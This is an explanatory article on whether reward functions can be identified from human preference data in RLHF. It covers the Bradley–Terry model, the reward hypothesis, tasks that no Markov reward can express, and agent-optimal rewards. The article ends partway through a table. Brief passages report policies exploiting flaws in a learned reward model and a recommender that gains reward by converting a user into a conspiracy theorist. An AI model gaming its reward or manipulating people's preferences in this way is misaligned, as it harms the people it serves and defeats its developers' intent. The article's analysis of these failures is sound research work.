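# Identifiability of reward functions from preference data and the optimal-reward assumption

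## Rewards, preference comparisons and what it means to identify a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks whose goal nobody knows how to write as a formula. People choose which they prefer of two behaviours, or of two answers from a language model. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward function, which gives a number to each step or answer. They then train the system to maximise the total of these numbers. The method first worked on simulated robots and Atari games, became famous through ChatGPT, and is now one of several stages in training most chat assistants.

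The method assumes that a "true reward" explains people's choices, that this reward captures the task objective (what the people who set the task want done), and that enough choices will reveal it. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if an unlimited supply of the data it produces would single it out. Rewards are usually partly identifiable, and how much that matters depends on what the reward is for.

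### A grid of nine cells

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. In a three-by-three grid with a goal in the top right corner, for example, the state is the cell where the agent stands, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. Each move earns a reward of −1, and the task ends when the agent reaches the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid task of this kind to illustrate a theory of how people compare behaviours, and the definitions below follow that paper.

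A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random with set probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of behaviour. The shortest route from the bottom left corner takes four moves, so its return is −4. Many tasks also use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same route has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439. The rest of the example uses no discount.

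The value of a state, V, is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Under the best policy on this grid, V is minus the number of moves remaining, so it is −4 in the bottom left corner and −2 in the centre. The value of an action, Q, is the reward for taking the action plus the value of the state it leads to. In the centre, moving right has Q = −1 + (−1) = −2, and moving left has Q = −1 + (−3) = −4. The advantage of an action is Q − V. Moving right has an advantage of 0 because no action is better, and moving left has an advantage of −2 because it wastes one step and takes another to undo.

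Raters rarely watch a whole task. They see a short stretch of behaviour, called a segment. The sum of the rewards in a segment is its partial return. Two moves from the centre to the goal and two moves from the centre to the bottom left corner both have a partial return of −2. Most RLHF work has assumed that raters judge segments by partial return, an assumption that Knox and colleagues dispute.

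The setting is simpler for language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer does not determine the next prompt in the standard set-up, and that developers usually apply no discount. There is only one step, so the return is the reward for the answer.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

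In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran the method as a loop. An agent acted in a game or a robot simulator. A person watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips and marked the better one, or a tie. A neural network fitted a reward function to the marks so far, and the agent trained on the network's predictions while the person compared new clips. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average query, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of the raters' time.

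Developers of language models turned the loop into a sequence of three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between the model's own answers and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model modified to output a single number. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 prompts in the third.

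The last stage includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Written out, the policy π should maximise

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer and r the learned reward. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref. It is zero when the two agree. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is imperfect, and an unrestrained policy may exploit its weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

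Leading models now go through further training stages. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct, so there is no hidden reward to infer from people's choices. Preference training still covers style and other qualities that no program can check, so the problem of recovering a reward from preferences remains where the task objective is hardest to state.

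### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of them use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two options have equal rewards, the rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. As the gap between the rewards grows, so does the chance that the rater picks the option with the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. The log-odds of preferring A to B, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of preferring A to the probability of preferring B, is exactly r_A − r_B.

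Suppose a great many raters compare three answers to the same prompt.

| Comparison | Share of choices | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 2.7 | 1 |
| B over C | 73.1% | 2.7 | 1 |
| A over C | 88.1% | 7.4 | 2 |

The reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B, which is 1 higher than the reward for C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the table, but so do 102, 101 and 100, or −5, −6 and −7. Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves every difference unchanged, so no further comparison of these answers can determine the constant.

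The third row provides a check, because under Bradley–Terry the first two log-odds determine the log-odds for A against C. If raters had preferred A to C just 73.1% of the time, no three rewards would fit, but the fitting procedure would still return three numbers. With every pair compared equally often, it would space the rewards about 0.68 apart and predict 66.5%, 66.5% and 79.7%, wrong in every row. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* With unlimited data, the fit recovers the true preference probabilities if they have the Bradley–Terry form. Otherwise it gives the nearest set of probabilities that do, with more weight on the pairs that raters compare more often. How closely real raters follow the formula is an empirical question.

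In practice developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are tied, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 below the rejected one, the loss is 2.13. The order of the two rewards is easy to get wrong. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) prints the formula with r_chosen − r_rejected in the exponent, and minimising that version would train a model to prefer what people rejected. Lambert's later book has the correct order. Pukdee and colleagues omit a minus sign from their finite-sample formula, though their general objective is correct. Code with the reversed sign runs without an error message, but the reward model it trains agrees with new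 human choices much less than half the time.

### Unlimited data and limited data

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the assumed model of how the data arise, leave exactly one candidate. It is partially identifiable if they rule out some candidates but leave more than one. In the example, the differences between A, B and C are identifiable, but the three rewards are only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat partial identifiability as normal in reward learning, because several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even in the limit of infinite data.

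With language models, preferences leave more than one constant undetermined. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a request for a poem, and nothing to the answers to a tax question, leaves every preference probability the same. A score of 7 for a poem and 3 for tax advice is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. These constants don't affect the training stage, because all answers to one prompt gain equally. But adding a constant at each step can do serious harm in a task that may end early. On the grid, raising the reward per move from −1 to +1 would teach the agent to stay away from the goal.

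What the data can identify also depends on the assumed noise. If raters always chose the answer with the higher reward, all three percentages in the table would be 100%. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would then fit no better than 50, 1 and 0, and the data would identify only the order of the rewards. Perfect raters reveal less than fallible ones because, under Bradley–Terry, the size of a gap can be inferred only from how often raters choose the answer with the lower reward.

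Knox and colleagues define identifiability less strictly. They consider a dataset in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits this dataset has the same set of optimal policies as the one that generated it. Under this definition, the data can leave a constant in the reward undetermined, as long as the constant doesn't change the optimal policies. Any claim that a reward is identifiable should therefore specify the data used and which differences between reward functions are ignored.

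Identifying rewards also requires comparisons that connect the items. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning the strength of preferences, restates the classical condition for a fixed list of items. The best-fitting rewards are unique up to a constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, which means that a chain of "beat at least once" leads from any item to any other. If raters compare A, B and C with one another, and D with E, but never compare across the two groups, adding 10 to the rewards of both D and E does not change the probability of any choice the raters make. An item that wins all its comparisons causes a different problem, because its best-fitting reward is infinite.

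Ford established identifiability for the classical Bradley–Terry model in 1957, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that the classical theory does not transfer directly to reward models. A reward model uses a single network to score every prompt-answer pair, including those that no rater has seen. Where the comparisons do not connect two pairs, their relative scores depend on how the network generalises, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not guarantee that those scores are correct.

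Sample size is a separate problem. If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A, the estimated gap is 0.99, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 raters, the interval shrinks to about 0.04 on either side of the estimate, but the constant remains unknown however many raters there are. Pukdee and colleagues also treat the two problems separately. They first establish what the fit recovers with unlimited data, then show that the speed of learning depends on how clear-cut the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the items.

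Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues show in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024; journal version in *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025) how severe the shortage of data is for language. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can form about 10^45 different sequences of only ten tokens, and people can label only a tiny fraction of them. They argue that many reward models fit the labelled part perfectly and that almost all of these are wrong elsewhere. They call the problem underdetermined, but it differs from partial identifiability because more labels would relieve it. Their analysis assumes that feedback reveals the exact reward of each labelled answer, which pairwise choices cannot do because they leave a constant free.

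### The optimal-reward assumption

The belief that RLHF recovers what people want combines two claims. The existence claim is that some reward function reflects the task objective and lies behind people's choices. The recovery claim is that enough preference data will find that function, or one that serves equally well. Together they make up the optimal-reward assumption. (Singh, Lewis and Barto use "optimal reward function" for something else: the reward that makes a particular learning agent do best on a separate measure, called fitness. "Agent-optimal reward" is a safer name for that.)

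Christiano and colleagues do not assume that a reward function always generates a person's preferences. By their definition, a reward function does so if the person prefers one segment to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. If such a function exists and is known, they write, one can use it to score the agent. If not, one can only watch the agent and judge whether it does what people asked. Their benchmark tasks came with a reward function that the experimenters hid from the agent. Success on those tasks is good evidence that the method can work when a suitable reward exists, but little evidence about tasks for which nobody has written one.

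Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the method's premises much further back. They list four assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields:

1. Human preferences and goals exist. They find this as early as Aristotle's *Topics*.
2. All preferences and goals can be quantified and measured. The line runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Ramsey's work on probability and belief.
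3. A higher reward means better behaviour. The word "reward" comes from the study of animal learning, where it measured how good an action was.
4. Problems of reward maximisation have optimal solutions. This comes from control theory, where engineers had clear criteria of success.

The existence claim depends on the first three assumptions, mainly the second, which is also the most disputed. Lambert and colleagues cite economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences, and others who doubt that preferences are more than a convenient way to summarise habits, norms and duties. The fourth assumption concerns training. A best policy clearly exists on the grid, but it is best only according to the given reward.

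None of the four amounts to the recovery claim, which enters through what Lambert and colleagues call presumptions, working habits without the same theoretical backing. These include the beliefs that finite data suffice for optimal solutions in complex environments, that pairwise preferences can stand in for human values, and that shifts in people's preferences do not make the reward unsuitable as a target. An inherited premise may still be true, but the history shows that the recovery claim has the thinnest support in the older theory. Lambert's book, which retells the history without the numbered list, calls accurate modelling of human preferences "an impossible problem to ever completely solve" but still treats the Bradley–Terry formula as a useful approximation.

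Chaudhari and colleagues call the hidden function the oracular reward. It assigns one fixed number to every pair of prompt and answer, and it is supposed to govern all the feedback that people give. They grant that it may be impossible to access or learn, but suggest that one may assume it exists under the "reward hypothesis", the view that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. They add that others challenge this view.

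That position is weaker than the optimal-reward assumption because it keeps the claim that a reward exists but drops the claim that it can be recovered. The existence claim also has a gap, since a reward that governs raters' feedback reflects the task objective only if the raters judge by that objective. Elsewhere, Chaudhari and colleagues say RLHF assumes that the user's objective can be expressed as a reward function and that a machine-learning model can approximate that function. The ability to approximate the reward does not guarantee recovery either, because a network may be able to represent the true reward perfectly even when other rewards fit the data equally well.

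In principle, RLHF succeeds if the new policy earns a higher oracular reward, on average, than the old one did. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the oracular reward, so developers can check only whether the new policy earns more of the learned reward, and this check may be uninformative where the reward model is inaccurate.

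## Checking that the task can be written as a reward

Preference data can recover a true reward only if one exists. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is the claim that one exists for every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it. Anyone about to collect preference data can check a task against these conditions.

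### Four axioms and a utility

Most of the conditions come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with fixed probabilities. Choosing a policy means choosing a lottery, because chance affects what happens next. The theorem rests on four axioms:

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or finds them equally good.
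2. Transitivity. Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
4. Continuity. If B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

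Preferences satisfy all four if and only if each outcome has a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof.

Continuity lets us measure utilities. Suppose a person ranks three answers A, B and C in that order. We can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the person finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. Giving A a utility of 30 and C a utility of 10 would put B at 24 and describe the same preferences, so utility is unique only up to scale and an added constant.

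Raters in RLHF almost never compare lotteries, so the gaps between rewards in a Bradley–Terry fit may not match the lotteries they would accept. Suppose 73% of choices favour A over B and 73% favour B over C. On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, the fit puts B at 0.5. An agent trained on that reward would give up B for a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, but a person who values B at 0.7 would refuse.

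### From a utility to a reward for each step

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function assigns a value to a whole history, while reinforcement learning usually gives a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms already allow a reward at each step, equal to the change in utility that the step brings. But this reward can depend on the entire history so far. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and its existence requires another axiom.

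Bowling and colleagues name it Temporal γ-Indifference; "the time axiom" will do for short. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. It plays the part of the discount factor. When γ(t) is 1, a person who has an equal chance of A and B does not mind which of them the step delays. In general, a step may shrink the difference between two futures or wipe it out, but it may never reverse their order.

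Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h) for every history h. A formal version of this theorem exists in the proof-checking language Lean. The reward is unique up to scale, because fixing the utility of an empty history at zero removes the freedom to add a constant. This fits the grid example, where raising the reward per move from −1 to +1 changed the task.

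### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from tasks instead of axioms. They define three kinds:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning courses of behaviour of a fixed length.

A reward expresses such a task if the values or returns it produces from the starting state meet the task's requirements. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there is at least one combination of task and environment in which no Markov reward expresses the task.

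An example needs only two states and two actions. An agent alternates between a left state and a right state, whatever it does, and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. Its four policies are 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the first digit is the action in the left state and the second is the action in the right. Only 12 and 21, which take different actions in the two states, are acceptable.

Suppose a Markov reward makes both 12 and 21 optimal. Because 12 is optimal, action 1 is a best action on the left and action 2 is a best action on the right. Because 21 is optimal, action 2 is also a best action on the left and action 1 is also a best action on the right. Any policy that takes a best action in each state is optimal, so 11 and 22 are optimal too, although the task forbids them.

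The algebra gives a slightly stronger result. Let the rewards be a₁ and a₂ on the left and b₁ and b₂ on the right. Starting on the left, policy 12 has the value (a₁ + γb₂) / (1 − γ²), and the others follow the same pattern. Adding them in pairs gives

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. So the task still cannot be written as a reward, even if the acceptable policies can have different values. The task violates the time axiom because the action taken on the left reverses the ranking of actions on the right. Action 2 on the right is better after action 1 on the left, but worse after action 2 on the left.

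Some other tasks can be written as a reward if the acceptable policies don't have to tie. Suppose every policy except 22 is acceptable. No Markov reward makes the other three equally good without making 22 just as good. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 values of 10, 5.3, 4.7 and 0, so all three acceptable policies beat 22.

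Such failures are common among random tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares are weak evidence about useful tasks, which people don't choose at random, but the paper also gives an ordinary task that has no Markov reward, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The paper includes an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment and the task, which people who resort to human comparisons rarely have.

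### Several objectives, risk and what might have been

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study tasks that people set in practice. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward would exist for any deterministic stationary policy. But training in a complex environment seldom reaches the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks imperfect ones.

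When a task has several objectives, a single Markov reward can express only a weighted sum of them. Suppose policy A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, policy B scores 0 and 10, and policy C scores 4 on both. Someone who judges a policy by its weaker score prefers C. But for any positive weights that add up to 1, C's weighted sum is 4, while the better of A and B gets at least 5.

A minimum standard causes a similar problem, which Bowling and colleagues trace to the axioms. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful system whose rate of dangerous errors is at most 2%.

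| System | Dangerous errors | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6 |
| B | 3% | 8 |
| C | 0% | 5 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5% | 5.5 |
| Half B, half C | 1.5% | 6.5 |

The developer prefers A to B because B breaks the rule. Mixing each with C reverses the preference, which violates independence. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals' drives also work as minimum criteria. According to that paper, the obstacle to writing these drives as a reward is the form each one takes, not how many there are, since a fixed function can combine many drives into a single value.

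A task violates continuity if it gives absolute priority to avoiding some outcome, so that no gain justifies any chance of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such preferences need a reward made of two numbers. The agent compares policies on safety first and uses the other number only to break ties. A single reward can approximate this with a large penalty, but the agent will still accept a small enough risk in exchange for a gain. With a penalty of 1,000,000, for example, a bonus of 1 justifies any risk below one in a million. For many tasks that is close enough, and some developers may prefer an agent that accepts tiny risks to one that sacrifices everything else to remove them.

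Attitudes to risk are also hard to express. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists represent caution by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total return. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across all possible trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, but a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

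Their last class, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" does not require the agent to go back. In a single known environment, a designer can list the states that allow a return and reward the agent accordingly, but no single reward expresses the task in every environment. Preference data are also limited here because a clip shows raters what the agent did and may not show whether it could have turned back.

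### Adding history to the state

One reply to these results is that the state was too small. If the two-state agent's state also records its last action, a reward of 1 for switching actions and 0 for repeating expresses the task exactly. Similarly, adding a running total of rewards to the state allows a reward to express a cautious attitude to returns. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods that use such enlarged states and can handle goals such as keeping a total within a range.

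Extra memory makes the reward harder to learn. In the two-state example, remembering one action doubles the number of rewards from four to eight. On the nine-cell grid, a reward that depends on the current cell and move has at most 36 values, but one that depends on the full sequence of ten moves can have more than a million. Raters must also see enough of the history to judge it, because they can't tell from a one-step clip of the two-state agent whether it switched. The practical aim is to keep the shortest record that includes everything the preferences depend on. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states conditions under which preferences over whole histories can be built up step by step, and uses that result to reduce the history to a smaller state.

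A language model's reward can already depend on much of the history it needs, because the reward model scores whole answers. It can therefore favour consistent spelling or a conclusion that follows from the opening, and it can be set to match any attitude to risk about an answer's quality. The Markov restriction matters more when an assistant acts over many steps and each step gets its own score. Keeping a longer record helps only with the time axiom, so preferences over complete histories must still satisfy the other four axioms.

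### Accepting an approximate reward

Another reply is that a reward can be useful without being exact. *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), goes further and proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It also states that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. A published response, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputes this. Skalse and Abate's theorems support the claim about weighted combinations, but the claim about risk holds in general only if the state contains enough history.

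Examples of hand-made rewards collected in *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) suggest treating a reward as an approximation of the task. Even the simple reward for winning at Go depended on a choice of rules for when a game ends and who has won. For the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers first rewarded progress around the track, and the agent learned to follow a fast opponent without risking an overtake. The researchers then added a reward for passing. They could make this correction because they could watch races and knew what winning was, but people who learn a reward from preferences often have no such independent measure of success.

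The fitted reward may also be a bad approximation. Suppose raters see two-step clips of the two-state agent and always prefer 12 and 21 to 11 and 22. If every such pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Markov reward under Bradley–Terry gives all four clips the same return and predicts 50% for each comparison, so the model learns nothing even though the raters agree perfectly. If comparisons of 12 with 11 dominate the data, the model learns that action 2 is better on the right and so wrongly ranks 22 above 21. High agreement among raters combined with poor predictions is therefore a sign that the reward model lacks information the raters use. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose, at worst, when a single reward approximates a task it cannot express.

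A developer can also replace the single Markov reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists alternatives that can express more, including constraints, ranked priorities and temporal logic, which describes the order in which events should happen. An alternative that expresses more in one respect can express less in another. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, linear temporal logic can only sort policies into two groups. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) proposes rewards that are complex numbers, for worlds in which the latest observation is not enough to predict what comes next. Learning any of these alternatives from comparisons requires a new account of how raters choose, because the Bradley–Terry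 formula uses the difference between two real numbers.

Abel and Ho add that a preference between behaviours does not determine a reward until someone has decided how rewards combine over time. Two researchers who choose different discount factors can therefore recover different rewards from the same preferences.

### Incomplete, circular and changing preferences

People setting a task often don't know what they want, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. The completeness axiom then fails. For example, someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy, yet not consider them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject this kind of incomparability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the usual way of collecting data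 forces raters to choose, which hides the pairs they cannot compare. It concludes that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start. That conclusion is too sweeping without evidence of how many pairs raters cannot compare, but forced choices cannot provide that evidence.

Slightly improving one of two answers can show whether raters are indifferent between them or find them incomparable. Suppose raters split evenly between a blunt, honest answer and a gentle, evasive one, and 90% of them prefer a slightly improved version of the blunt answer to the original. If the original two were equally good, the improved version should also beat the gentle answer about 90% of the time. If raters still split evenly between the improved version and the gentle answer, no set of rewards fits, because the gentle answer would need the same reward as both versions of the blunt one, and those two rewards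 must differ.

Circular preferences violate transitivity. If 60% of choices favour A over B, 60% favour B over C and 60% favour C over A, the three log-odds add up to about 1.2, but the corresponding reward differences must add up to 0, so no reward function can fit these preferences exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) finds that a more detailed representation of the answers can make this problem worse, because a coarse one may treat the answers in a cycle as identical and so hide the cycle. Cycles can also arise when raters are each consistent but disagree with one another.

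Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence that people choose irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This defends the claim that a reward exists, but makes the reward harder to recover. Preference data consist of choices, so if the choices depart from the goal, recovering the reward requires knowing how they depart from it.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want to see conspiracy material now but would want it once converted, so exposure reverses his ranking of what should come next, which violates the time axiom. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur receives -100 for the first exposure and +100 for each later one,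 so converting him gives a positive total in any run of more than two steps. A system that follows his initial preferences does not convert him, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one.

Adding Bob's state of mind to the state would let a reward describe both sets of preferences, but whoever sets the task would still have to decide which set should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the need for this decision, because they can show only what Bob prefers at each time.

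### Questions to ask before collecting data

1. Whose preferences count, and as of when? Could the system change them?
2. Are there pairs that a careful rater would decline to rank? If so, does the form offer "cannot compare" as well as "equally good"?
3. Does the task include a minimum standard, or a priority that no gain may override? Would a large penalty be close enough?
4. Does the worth of a step depend on earlier steps? What is the shortest record that captures this, and do the segments show it to raters?
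5. Does the task concern what the agent could do, as well as what it does?
6. Will the reward have to rank imperfect policies, or work in environments that the raters have not seen?

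## Choosing between the task objective and a different training reward

An agent with a short lifetime, a crude learning method or poor senses may do a task better if it trains on a different reward from the one that expresses the task exactly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew this idea from evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet animals also find play and exploration rewarding in themselves, probably because these helped their ancestors reproduce. The designer of an artificial agent can likewise use one measure to judge the agent and another to train it.

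### Fitness and the agent-optimal reward

A fitness function F gives a score to an agent's whole history, such as the number of meals it ate. The agent learns from a reward function r instead, and the designer judges r by the fitness of the history that results. Given an agent A, a set R of candidate rewards and a probability distribution over environments, the agent-optimal reward is

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

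where h is the history that A produces when it learns from r in an environment drawn from the distribution. The expectation averages over environments and over chance events within each lifetime.

A finite set of candidate reward functions always has a best member, or several that tie, but an infinite set may have none. Suppose an agent makes a single choice and picks the fitter action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−r)), where r is the reward for that action and the alternative earns 0. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95%, and the probability keeps rising with r, so no reward is best. If rewards are capped at 1, the best choice is r = 1. Singh and colleagues kept all rewards between −1 and 1 and tried a finite grid of values.

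The same example shows why the answer depends on the agent. If the agent always picks the action with the higher reward, every positive r is equally good.

If R includes a reward for exactly the events that raise fitness, the agent-optimal reward by definition does at least as well. How much better it does has to be measured by experiment. F can also score histories in ways that no Markov reward can express, such as counting how often the two-state agent switches actions.

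### Penalties for thirst and rewards for opening boxes

In the first experiment, Hungry-Thirsty, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between lifetimes. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and eating relieved hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, so drinking did not directly increase fitness.

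The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q for every action in every state and corrects it after each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one included such a penalty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but it then ate too little. The bottom row gives the agent a higher reward for being thirsty after a meal than for not being thirsty, but Singh and colleagues ignored steps without hunger when they calculated the penalty because those steps were so rare.

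The negative rewards also help the agent explore. Its value estimates start near zero, so when familiar actions earn slightly less than zero, untried ones look better. Reward functions that gave exactly zero for every step when the agent was hungry performed very badly, probably because they didn't encourage exploration in this way.

In the second experiment, Boxes, two boxes sat in corners of the same grid. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 rewards. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness.

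The best reward for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box raised the reward by 0.04. The agent practised on empty boxes and began eating at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared at step 10,000. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning about the boxes at that point.

A different reward was best when food was present throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. Under that reward, reported in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), a hungry agent earned 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open, depending on the state of the other box, and between −0.05 and −0.01 otherwise. Both versions used the same learning method, so the best reward depends on the environment and lifetime as well as on the agent.

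### Why the gain depends on the agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), attribute these gains to the agent's limits. If an agent's return equalled its fitness and it could always find the behaviour with the highest expected return, it would achieve the highest possible expected fitness. A different reward can therefore help only if something stops the agent from finding that behaviour.

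In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a thesis by Sorg (2011), an agent without limits is the best of all possible rules for turning histories into actions. Such an agent must make the best use of everything its designer knows about the likely environments, so a fast computer that runs a crude learning method still counts as limited.

Sorg tested the claim by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and from the farthest cells the agent had to plan eight steps ahead to find a path to it. Each candidate reward function combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently. At depth 0 the agent acted at random under any reward function, so the bonus made no difference. At intermediate depths the bonus helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. From depth 8 the gain disappeared. The argument already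 guarantees no gain at depth 8, so the experiment is informative mainly about how much the bonus helps at smaller depths.

The gain was much larger when the agent could not see the worm from a distance. This agent planned without any limit on depth, but its model of the world used only its current observation, so it kept expecting food where it had eaten before. Singh and colleagues report the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps:

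| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
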